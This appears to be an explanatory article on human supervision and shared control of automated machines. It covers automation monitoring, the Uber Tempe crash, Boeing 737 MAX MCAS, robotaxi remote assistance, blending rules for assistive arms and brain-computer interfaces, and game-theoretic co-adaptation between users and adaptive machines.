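Monitoring fails because people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator has no good way to judge whether those decisions are right.

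Takeovers fail because the operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to step in during an emergency has no such time and must act on very little information. Their manual skill may also have faded, so their corrections may make the process oscillate. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on training. Her paper is an argument based on experience in process plants and cockpits and includes no experiment.

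Psychologists and engineers call the missing picture situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley and her colleague Esin Kiris tested whether automation reduces it. Participants solved navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Depending on the group, the program gave no help, offered advice, or made the decisions itself. Then it failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well, though they had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others. The loss was smaller when people stayed involved in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving information instead of actively working with it.

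That experiment involved decisions at a screen, so it does not show how many seconds a driver or pilot would lose. A later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, complicates the result. Thirty people did a fast-moving control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. Automating the execution of decisions helped most while everything worked, but it slowed recovery after a failure. Automating the choice between options did not reduce situation awareness. Readiness to take over therefore seems to depend on whether the person has kept carrying out the task by hand, and a designer cannot assume that someone will be ready just because they made the decisions.

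### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

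The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour and was more than 100 metres away. An attentive driver could have stopped in about half that distance. But the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and to rely on the operator during that second. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

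*Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB's finding that the vehicle's operator was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, but noticing the danger took almost all of that time, and she turned the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the impact.

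The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and said that she would probably have had enough time if she had been paying attention. It also criticised Uber for a weak safety culture and for doing too little about operators who grow complacent. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. NTSB investigators noted that she had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, well within Bainbridge's half hour. The software gave her no reason to look up until it was too late to act.

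### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was not looking, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft noticed at once that something was wrong and tried to correct it until they crashed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both accidents, the actuator was the motor of the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down. Boeing had added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. MCAS used a single sensor at a time, which gave false readings in both accidents. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with a switch on the control column,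 but if the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise uncommanded movement of the stabiliser and respond within about four seconds. It also assumed that if the switch on the column was not enough, they would cut power to the stabiliser motor, as they had learned to do for other stabiliser faults. An NTSB review in 2019 found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses by simulating only the stabiliser movement, not the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, those effects included a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. According to a US congressional investigation, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

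The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea. The day before, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had met the same fault on the same aircraft. After several nose-down movements, they cut the power to the motor and completed the flight. They found the right response, but it took them far longer than four seconds.

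The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the first accident and cut power to the stabiliser motor within about 40 seconds of the system's first activation. By then, the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. While the motor had power, the pilots' commands moved the stabiliser, so they passed the first test of effective control. They failed the third because MCAS prevailed by repeating its command. Boeing's four seconds allowed for noticing the problem and acting on it, but the pilots spent most of their time understanding it.

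### One person and several machines

Companies would like one person to supervise many machines, so that each machine gets only a small part of the person's attention. Researchers who study robots estimate the limit from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working well again. The largest number of machines for one person is then

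N = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If each robot runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person could look after eleven robots. If the person first needs half a minute to work out what has happened to each robot, each interaction takes a minute and a half, and the limit drops to seven.

The formula also assumes that robots need help one at a time. *Reverse to Advance (2026)*, a paper on a training method for robots, measured how much help one robot needed in four handling tasks and calculated that an operator supervising ten would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The paper points out that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In the most demanding task, a robot needs help about 3% of the time. If robots fail independently, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one of the other nine needs help when a robot calls.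 The resulting delay is acceptable for a robot handling test tubes, but not for a car heading for a lorry at 50 kilometres per hour.

Even when a machine can safely wait for a person, the delay can cancel out the machine's benefit. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots (2026)* simulated robots that carry supplies around a hospital and call staff when they need help. Scaled to a 100-bed hospital, the demand for help rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to between 96 and 100 minutes with four. Every fleet delivered more items late than human porters did alone. With two robots, the share of late urgent deliveries rose by 0.82 percentage points, and the paper attributes the result mainly to the robots' need for help and the resulting queues.

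### Remote help for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless taxis have the same problem on public roads. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles (2026)* distinguishes remote control, in which a remote worker steers and brakes the car, from remote assistance, in which the worker gives it high-level instructions. For example, the worker might tell the car whether a stopped vehicle ahead is likely to move off soon. Remote control is much more sensitive to delay. In a test between two Hungarian cities, the signal's round trip took about 120 milliseconds, including the time for software and actuators, which the paper considers good enough for city speeds. At those speeds, a car travels less than two metres in that time. But someone who has just connected to a car in an unfamiliar street may need many seconds to understand the traffic, and a faster network would not reduce that time.

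Robotaxi companies therefore prefer assistance. *When Stopping Fails (2026)* reports that one company told US lawmakers its remote workers only advise the car when it requests help and do not "control, steer, or drive" it. The paper mentions a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. Whether 70 are enough depends on how many cars request help at once, and cars in the same city tend to need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that some answers came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion, according to the company.

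Software can help workers decide which car to look at first. *FleetAgent (2026)* proposes a system that picks out the cars most likely to need attention and summarises each one's situation from short network messages. This shortens the time workers need to notice and understand a problem, provided the software picks the right cars. If it overlooks one, the worker gets no warning, like Bainbridge's operator with a broken alarm.

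### When the machine can reach a safe state

Supervision works much better if the machine can make itself safe without help, because the situation then doesn't get worse while the person decides what to do. On the test track, the obstacle came into view when the Volvo was 58 metres away. If a driver had not reacted by then, a self-driving car could have stopped in that distance by braking at about 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The driver could then have taken a minute to decide how to get past. The woman with the powered arm could supervise a drinking routine in the same way if the arm held the cup level and away from her face whenever it ran into difficulty.

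Bainbridge recommended that industrial plants shut down automatically where a shutdown is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was essential "whatever the investment needed". If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. An aircraft, however, cannot shut down in flight, and someone has to keep it stable until it lands.

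Stopping a car is usually possible but not always safe. A robotaxi that halts on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine creates a new danger. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over for safety, dragging her about six metres and making her injuries worse. *When Stopping Fails* argues that a stopped car needs human guidance to get out of such situations, and that engineers have to put this guidance into a form the car can interpret without ambiguity.

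The machine also has to detect that it needs to stop. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 takeovers in which a car was rapidly closing in on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the vehicle was clearly visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. The recordings do not show whether a sensor or the software was at fault. But a car that has not registered an obstacle will not brake for it or request help, so the driver has only the time left after noticing it unaided.

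## Who decides the movement when person and machine command together?

Under shared control, the person and the machine command the actuator at the same time instead of taking turns, as a supervisor and a machine do. Nobody has to take over, but the machine's command can outweigh the person's without a visible handover. Suppose the woman with the powered arm steers left towards the water while the software steers right towards the coffee. The rule that combines the two commands determines which way the hand moves.

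### Linear blending

The usual rule is a weighted average. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, wrote it as

u = (1 − α) u_person + α u_machine

where u is the command that reaches the motors and α is the assistance weight. They showed that many earlier methods fit this rule and differ in how they set α. Software that pushes an arm away from obstacles keeps α constant. A robot that takes over to finish a grasp once the hand is close switches α from 0 to 1. The weight can also differ between parts of a movement. In one arrangement that Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe, the person positions the hand while the robot controls its orientation or grip force. That amounts to an α of 0 for position and 1 for grip.

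Averaging helps when the person's signal is noisy and the machine has the right goal. If decoder noise pushes the hand sideways at 4 centimetres per second while the machine aims straight at the cup, an α of 0.5 halves the drift and an α of 0.9 cuts it to 0.4 centimetres per second.

When the goals differ, the same arithmetic works against the user. Let −1 be full speed towards the water and +1 full speed towards the coffee. The woman commands −1 and the machine +1, so

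u = (1 − α)(−1) + α(+1) = 2α − 1

At an α of 0.3, the hand moves towards the water at 40% of full speed. At 0.5 it stands still. At 0.7 it moves towards the coffee at 40% of full speed, although she opposes it as hard as she can. Her opposition still slows the hand, so she passes the first test of effective control, that the output changes with her command. She fails the third, that her goal prevails in a conflict.

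The limit of 0.5 holds only if the user and the machine can command the same maximum speed. If the user's strongest command is m times the machine's, the user can reverse the motion only while α is below m/(1 + m). A user whose decoder rarely gets beyond half speed has m = 0.5 and loses control of the direction at α = 1/3. Users with the weakest signals are therefore the easiest to outweigh, although they need the most help.

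Dragan and Srinivasa proved that under blending, the user can always find a command that moves the arm, except in contrived cases such as a machine that exactly cancels every command. The proof does not guarantee that the user can choose the direction. With α at 0.7 and the machine at +1, every command the woman can give, from −1 to +1, produces a movement between +0.4 and +1, so the hand never goes to the water.

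### How a wrong guess gains authority

The machine's command depends on its prediction of the person's goal. The simplest method picks the object nearest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic prediction", because it ignores how the hand got there. A better method compares the hand's route with the shortest route to each object. Say the coffee is 30 centimetres from where the hand started and the water is 40. The hand has travelled 20 centimetres and is now 18 from the coffee and 21 from the water. The coffee is nearer, but the total route to it would be at least 38 centimetres, a detour of 8, while the route to the water would be at least 41, a detour of 1. In Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, a goal becomes exponentially less likely as the detour grows. If the likelihood falls to 37% of its previous value with every 5 centimetres of detour, and the person wants each drink equally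 often, the water has a probability of about 80%.

Eight people tested the methods by controlling a robot arm with their body movements. The table always held two objects, and participants always had to grasp the farther one, a case the nearest-object rule tends to get wrong. However, once the machine helps move the hand, the hand's route partly reflects the machine's prediction, so the route is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

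Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on how confident the machine is in its guess. One of their measures of confidence is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which confidence drops to zero. The designer decides how closely α follows c. "Timid" assistance keeps α low even when confidence is high, and "aggressive" assistance raises it even when confidence is low. The table below sets α equal to c, with D at 40 centimetres. The software has wrongly guessed the coffee, and the woman commands full speed away from it. Minus signs mean that the hand moves away from the coffee.

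| Distance to the coffee | α without a cap | Hand's speed | Hand's speed with α capped at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 20 cm | 0.50 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 10 cm | 0.75 | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| 5 cm | 0.88 | +0.75 | −0.20 |

Without the cap, the woman can no longer correct the movement once the hand is within 20 centimetres of the coffee. From there, every centimetre closer raises the machine's confidence, which raises α and moves the hand faster towards the coffee. If the hand approaches at 20 centimetres per second, it reaches this point one second after the assistance starts. With a loop delay of half a second, she can correct the movement only if the mistake becomes visible in the first half second.

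With the machine's share capped at 40%, she can reverse the hand at any distance, though only at a fifth of full speed. But at least 60% of her decoder's noise always gets through, so the hand is less steady over the last few centimetres to the right cup. The right cap also depends on how strong a command she can give. If her strongest command is half the machine's, the hand moves at 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 = +0.1, still towards the coffee, and she would need a cap below one third to reverse it.

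A designer can also reduce α while the choice is still open. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, trained software to give the person more authority at decision points, such as where the robot could pass an obstacle on either side or head for either of two goals. The software detects these points when the directions it rates as reasonable fall into separate groups. This should protect the woman's choice while the two cups lie in different directions. It probably helps less once the hand has passed the point where the paths divide, because the coffee then looks like the only sensible option. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that α should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself.

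### Assistance without a single guess

A machine that has to settle on a goal before it helps does little while the goal is unclear, which may be most of the movement. Javdani and colleagues avoided this in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). Their software keeps a probability for every possible goal and updates it with each command from the user. For each goal, it estimates the cost (for example, the time) of finishing the task after each possible movement. It then chooses the movement with the lowest average cost, weighted by the probabilities:

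a* = the movement a that minimises Σ p(g) × Q_g(a)

Here p(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the expected cost of reaching g if the next movement is a.

If two cups stand close together at the far end of the table and are equally likely to be the user's goal, moving forward brings the hand closer to both, so the arm moves forward at once and turns towards one of them later. An exact solution would have to plan for everything the software might learn on the way, which takes too much computing. The method therefore assumes that the goal will be known after the next step, so it never slows down just to give the user time to make the choice clear.

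This method treats a conflicting command mainly as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the software puts the odds at 19 to 1 that the woman wants the coffee rather than the water, and she starts to steer towards the water. If each reading of her command is three times as likely when she wants water as when she wants coffee, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, then 2 to 1, and the third reading makes water more likely. With a noisy decoder, each reading might be only 1.2 times as likely, and it would take 17 readings to favour water. At ten readings a second, that takes 0.3 seconds with the good decoder and 1.7 seconds with the poor one, which is long enough for the hand to reach the coffee. The real delay would be longer because decoder errors tend to persist from one reading to the next.

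In a user study, participants finished tasks faster and with less input using Javdani and colleagues' method than using one that picked a goal and then blended the person's commands with the machine's. But their ratings were mixed because they had to give up some control for the speed.

### Forces on a shared handle

In haptic shared control, the person and a motor both push on the same control, such as a steering wheel, and only that control's position goes to the actuator. Abbink and colleagues have worked on this approach for steering wheels and accelerator pedals. A driver who disagrees with the machine feels the conflict immediately, whereas the woman with the arm notices only when she sees the hand going the wrong way.

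A simple model treats the driver's arms and the motor as two springs that pull the wheel towards different angles. The wheel settles where the pulls balance:

θ = (k_person θ_person + k_machine θ_machine) / (k_person + k_machine)

where θ is the wheel's angle and k is the stiffness of each spring. This is linear blending again, with

α = k_machine / (k_person + k_machine)

The driver, however, can change α by tensing their muscles. Suppose the driver's target for the wheel is −10 degrees and the machine's is +10. If both are equally stiff, the wheel stays at 0. If the driver tenses up and becomes three times as stiff as the motor, α falls to 0.25 and the wheel turns to −5. To reach −10 at that stiffness, the driver has to push as if aiming for about −17, and keep pushing for as long as the two targets differ.

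Engineers can limit the motor's force so that an ordinary driver can always overpower it, which has the same effect as the cap in the coffee example. A driver who is tired, frail or holding the wheel with one hand has less strength to resist the motor. The method also requires a limb that can push back. A person who steers with brain signals applies no muscle force, so engineers have to limit the machine's authority in the software instead.

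Force guidance is also common in remote handling, where "virtual fixtures" steer the operator's hand along a planned path. Dragan and Srinivasa treat these as a form of blending too, with the stiffness of the guidance corresponding to α.

### A copilot for brain signals

Engineers can also let software learn how to assist. Lee, Lee and colleagues tested two AI "copilots" with signals from an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which reads brain activity from the scalp. They described the work in a 2024 preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, and in a 2025 journal version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. Four people completed the experiments, three without impairments and a man paralysed from the waist down. He steered left or right by trying to move his left or right leg, up by trying to move both,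 and down by keeping still.

People look where they want to go, and eye movements show up in EEG recordings, so a decoder can appear to detect intended movements when it is detecting eye movements. To prevent this, the team trained the decoder on a task in which the target's position was unrelated to the movement the participant was attempting. They then checked that neither the target's position nor the direction of gaze could be recovered from the signals the decoder used.

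The first copilot helped move a cursor to one of eight targets arranged in a circle. It learned by trial and error in a simulation with artificial brain commands, which rewarded it for moving towards the correct target and penalised it for moving away. In use, it received the cursor's position and the decoded commands, but not the correct target. It assigned each target a probability, and more probable targets pulled the cursor more strongly.

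Participants had to keep the cursor on a 2.3-centimetre target for half a second. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot raised the rate of hits 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant and 2.1-fold for the others. The preprint gave slightly higher figures, 4.3 and 2.3. Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. The median time between first touching a target and settling on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, while the time to the first touch did not change significantly. Participants could apparently bring the cursor to the target by themselves but needed the copilot to hold it there.

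The second copilot, for a robotic arm, followed a fixed rule rather than a learned policy. A camera and an existing vision model located coloured blocks and crosses on a table. The participant steered the arm, and whenever it came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or a cross, the copilot made it pick up or put down a block. In the simpler of two tasks, participants moved one block to one cross. Without the copilot, they had to trigger each grasp by holding the arm still above the block. The paralysed participant succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together improved from 25 to 63 successes out of 80.

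In the harder task, participants moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order. The paralysed participant did this seven times with the copilot. The 93% success rate mentioned earlier is the share of blocks that ended up in the right place. It is much higher than his 10 out of 32 in the simpler task, partly because he could correct mistakes in the harder one, while a single wrong pick in the simpler one counted as a failure. A typical run took him about six and a half minutes, compared with a little over two for the others. The preprint reports unaided attempts only at the simpler task, although UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the university's announcement, describes him as unable to complete the harder one without AI.

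The evidence for paralysed users comes from one person. The team also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but stopped because their attempts to move their legs did not produce clear enough signals. Those two might have managed with other mental commands, which the team did not try. The participant's injury is at chest level, which normally leaves the arms working, so he would not need a robotic arm.

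### What the copilot would achieve alone

Running the copilot on scrambled brain signals would show how much of the result came from the participant, but the preprint's main text reports no such test. For the arm, the task's design allows an estimate of what it would show. The copilot acts only when the arm is already close to a block, so it would never start on its own. With scrambled signals, the arm would wander and pick up whatever it came near. The team chose the block and the cross at random for each attempt, so the arm would get each one right at most one time in four, and both right in at most about 2 of 32 attempts. The paralysed participant succeeded in 10. Luck would produce that result in fewer than one in ten thousand such experiments, so his commands must have influenced which block went where.

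No such argument works for the cursor, because a machine could score without any input from the user by visiting all eight targets in turn. Resting on a wrong target did not end an attempt, and participants had 24 seconds. The copilot had not learned to do this, and the unchanged time to first touch suggests the participants did most of the steering. But only a test with scrambled signals could show how often the cursor would have drifted onto the right target anyway.

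The arm copilot also chose the wrong target at least once. In four of the paralysed participant's seven long runs, the team used a more elaborate rule that also took into account the direction of his command. Under this rule, the arm once picked up a block out of sequence and twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. A participant could undo a wrong pick by returning the block to where it had been. This override is adequate for wooden blocks, but a mistake with coffee may be irreversible by the time the user can correct it.

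### Three levels of autonomy

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to divide control between a person and a robot. Fifteen pairs of healthy people tried all three in a simulated kitchen, where each person had a robot to fetch food and drink. Under assisted teleoperation, they drove the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and imagined a hand movement to choose what to do with it. Under shared autonomy, they only had to look at a destination, and the robot drove there by itself. Under full automation, they used imagined movements to choose a meal and a drink from pictures, and the robot did the rest.

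| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pairs that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average time when successful | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average interaction time | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be chance. The kinds of failure are more informative. A pair failed if it ran out of time or if a robot delivered a wrong item. No pair ran out of time under full automation, so in all five failures the robots, working quickly and without further help, must have delivered food or drink the user had not chosen.

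The brain signal was the weak point. In tests outside the task, the decoder distinguished imagined left from right movements with 59% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Users could correct a wrong choice by clenching the jaw before the robot started, and the software recognised a clench with 96% accuracy. Under full automation, a pair had to make four two-way choices, a meal and a drink for each person. At 59% accuracy, all four would be right only about 12% of the time. If users corrected every error they saw, at 96% accuracy, that would rise to about 85%, even if the brain signals were pure noise. The observed 67% is much closer to the second figure, so jaw clenches probably determined most of the choices. This is a rough estimate, because the decoder may have performed differently during the task, where it needed three matching readings in a row.

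The jaw clench override only switched the robot to the other option, so the user could not reject both, and it stopped working once the robot had begun. Several participants wanted more feedback and a way to intervene under full automation. Douglas and colleagues also point out that the comparison depends on their choice of inputs. If users had selected their meals by eye under full automation, the comparison might have favored it.

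### Control or performance

Participants in the kitchen experiment generally preferred full automation, which they found easiest to use and least demanding. But when Kim and colleagues tested an assistive arm with people who had spinal cord injuries, the users preferred the manual mode to the autonomous one for tasks such as grasping, according to Dragan and Srinivasa. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* likewise notes that users have wanted more control, even though highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control.

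Dragan and Srinivasa offer an explanation for the disagreement. In their study, people preferred aggressive assistance on hard tasks, where it saved a lot of effort, and were divided on easy ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the manual and autonomous modes took about the same time, so users gave up little by keeping control. In the kitchen experiment, manual control failed 13 times out of 15, so few people would choose it.

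The choice of participants also matters, because a healthy volunteer loses nothing by giving up control in a simulation. For someone who depends on others for every meal, choosing how to pick up a cup may be one of the few decisions left to them. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that people with severe impairments may value control more than their participants did. Neither a preference nor the feeling of control shows whether the machine would yield in a conflict.

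One solution is to let each user set how much the machine assists. In a project described on Northwestern University's *Shared Control* page, people with and without spinal cord injuries said how they wanted control to be shared, and the researchers adjusted the blending rule to match. This accounts for differences between users, but someone who chooses strong assistance because it usually works well may not discover until the machine makes a wrong prediction that, past a certain point, they can't override it.

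### Estimating how the person behaves

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) tries to adjust a robot's assistance from moment to moment to the way a person actually behaves. It starts from the observation that people rarely act as perfectly rational partners. Before the interaction, the software computes a set of possible human behaviours. In the simplest, the person ignores the robot and acts as if alone. The software then computes the robot's best response to that behaviour, the next human behaviour as a response to that robot, and so on.

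During the interaction, the software predicts how the system would move under each of these behaviours and compares the predictions with what happens. It adds up the errors, giving less weight to older ones:

R_new = λ R_old + ρ

where ρ is the latest prediction error and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old errors fade. Each behaviour gets a probability proportional to e^(−βR), where β sets how sharply the software favours the better fit. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the behaviours. It only has to observe the system's movement, so it does not need to measure the person's command. In simulations, this gave the robot a lower accumulated cost than responding only to the most likely behaviour or averaging the prepared responses. The "people" in these tests were simulated as well.

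The probabilities only compare the behaviours with each other, so they don't show whether any of them fits well. With β at 1, errors of 1 and 2 give the first behaviour a probability of 73%, and so do errors of 10 and 11. The highest probability can therefore stay just as high when a person does something that none of the behaviours covers. Inferring goals from a fixed list has the same weakness. If the woman wants to push the coffee aside to reach the napkins, and the list contains only "coffee" and "water", the software will assign her movement to one of the two drinks.

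Ascencio Trejo and colleagues' model also assumes that the person and the robot share a goal. Both minimise the same cost function, so the software takes the goal as given and estimates only how the person pursues it. It might learn that the woman reacts late or overcorrects, and adapt its help to that. If she wants the water while the robot is moving towards the coffee, the method cannot represent the disagreement, and the software treats her attempt to turn the hand around as a poor way of reaching for the coffee.

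## Who ends up in control when person and machine learn from each other?

People change their behavior as they learn how software responds to them, so software that estimates their behavior has to keep adjusting too. Researchers call this co-adaptation. For example, if a woman's powered arm keeps stopping short of a cup, she will steer harder. If the decoder starts to amplify her signals at the same time, the arm overshoots, and both she and the decoder have to correct again.

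Engineers could stop the decoder from adapting, but probably not for long. According to *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, keeping an interface stable over long use is difficult, partly because of the device and partly because the user changes. Adaptation can also improve accuracy. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a system that used the brain's responses to errors to keep updating its decoder, and became about 20% more accurate during a six-hour experiment with ten people. But a gain in accuracy does not show whether the person or the decoder adjusted to the other, or whose goal the result serves.

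### Why two learners form a game

*A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) modelled the user and the decoder as two agents that each adapt to the other. In its simulations, decoding improved as both adapted. The user and the algorithm can also have different goals, because the algorithm reduces whatever quantity its designers chose. The software of an exoskeleton might save battery power, for example, while the wearer tries to save effort. How well each does depends on what both do, which makes the situation a game in the mathematical sense, even if neither is trying to beat the other.

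Such a game can settle at different equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. Two parties tend to reach one if each responds to the other's current action.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one party, the leader, chooses an action by taking into account how the other, the follower, will respond. For example, someone who knows that the exoskeleton will match any force they apply can choose their force accordingly. If the follower has a single best response to each action, the leader does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium, since the leader could always choose the Nash action.

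In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule that sets its action according to what the follower does. For example, a car park owner can get drivers to leave within two hours without ordering them to, by charging enough for the third hour that leaving is each driver's best choice.

### A game with a cursor and a bar

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested which of these outcomes real people reach. They recruited three groups of 20 people online. Each participant moved a cursor left and right with a mouse or a touchscreen and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The cursor's position set a number h, from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right. An algorithm chose a second number, m, which the participants could not see. The height of the bar depended on both numbers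 and represented the person's cost,

c_person = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

The algorithm had a different cost:

c_machine = m²/2 − hm + h²

The machine's cost can also be written as (m − h)²/2 + h²/2. For any cursor position h, the cost is lowest when m = h, so the machine's best response is to copy the cursor. The cost is lowest overall when h is also zero, so the machine's optimum is (0, 0). The machine sets only m directly, so it can reach this point only if the person moves the cursor to zero.

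The person's best response to a fixed m is h = m/3 − 2/15, where the slope of their cost with respect to h is zero. At the Nash equilibrium, m = h also holds, so h = m = −0.2.

If the person leads, they can assume that m will equal h. Replacing m with h in their cost gives 2h²/5 − 4h/25 + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. The equations therefore predict that people will move the cursor to opposite sides of the screen depending on whether they treat the machine's number as fixed or as following theirs. The costs in the table below come from putting each pair of actions into the two formulas.

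| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Consistent expectations (second experiment) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |

### A faster machine helps the person

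In the first experiment, the algorithm adjusted its number 60 times a second by the rule

m_new = m + r (h − m)

where r is the adaptation rate. At r = 0.003, the machine needs about five and a half seconds to close most of a gap between its number and the cursor. At r = 0.3, it needs a twentieth of a second, and at r = 1 it copies the cursor outright. Each participant played two 40-second rounds at each of seven rates, in random order.

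When the machine adapted at the slowest rate, participants settled close to the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted at the fastest, they settled close to the equilibrium in which the person leads. The person's cost is 44% lower at that equilibrium than at the Nash equilibrium, and the machine's cost is the same at both. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) also reports that the machine's adaptation rate affects where such a game ends.

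Speed helps because it lets people see the full consequences of what they do. If the machine responds at once, the bar shows the combined effect of both numbers each time the mouse moves, so the person can search for the best combination. With a slow machine, the bar at first shows only the effect of the person's own move. If the machine's number starts at 0, the person's best response is −0.13, which lowers their cost to 0.087. The machine then drifts to −0.13, the person moves to −0.18, the machine follows, and both end up at −0.2. Each move lowers the person's cost at that moment, but the cost ends up about two-thirds higher than it was after the first move.

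The slowest rate in the experiment was zero, with the machine's number fixed at −0.2, so that condition tested only whether people find their best response to a machine that does not move. The lowest non-zero rates are better evidence of what happens with a slow learner. The result also depends on how people learn. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if participants had followed the slope of their own cost at each moment, treating m as fixed, changing the machine's rate would not have changed where the game can settle.

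### A machine that adjusts its rule

In the other two experiments, the machine set m from the cursor's position using a rule, or policy, which it changed between rounds. The basic rule was m = s × h, where the slope s determines how closely the machine's number follows the cursor. In both experiments s started at 1, the value at which the person leads.

In the second experiment, the algorithm added a small constant to its number in every other round and recorded how far the person moved in response. It used this to estimate how the person reacts to it and to calculate the best slope for that reaction. The participants adapted to the new slope, so the algorithm had to estimate again, ten times in all. In theory this process ends when each party's expectation of the other is correct, at a slope of about 1.35. The final slopes were consistent with that prediction, and the actions had moved most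 of the way to the predicted point. The algorithm's better model of the person did not lower its own cost, which at the predicted point is more than double the starting value. The person's cost there is a quarter lower than at the start.

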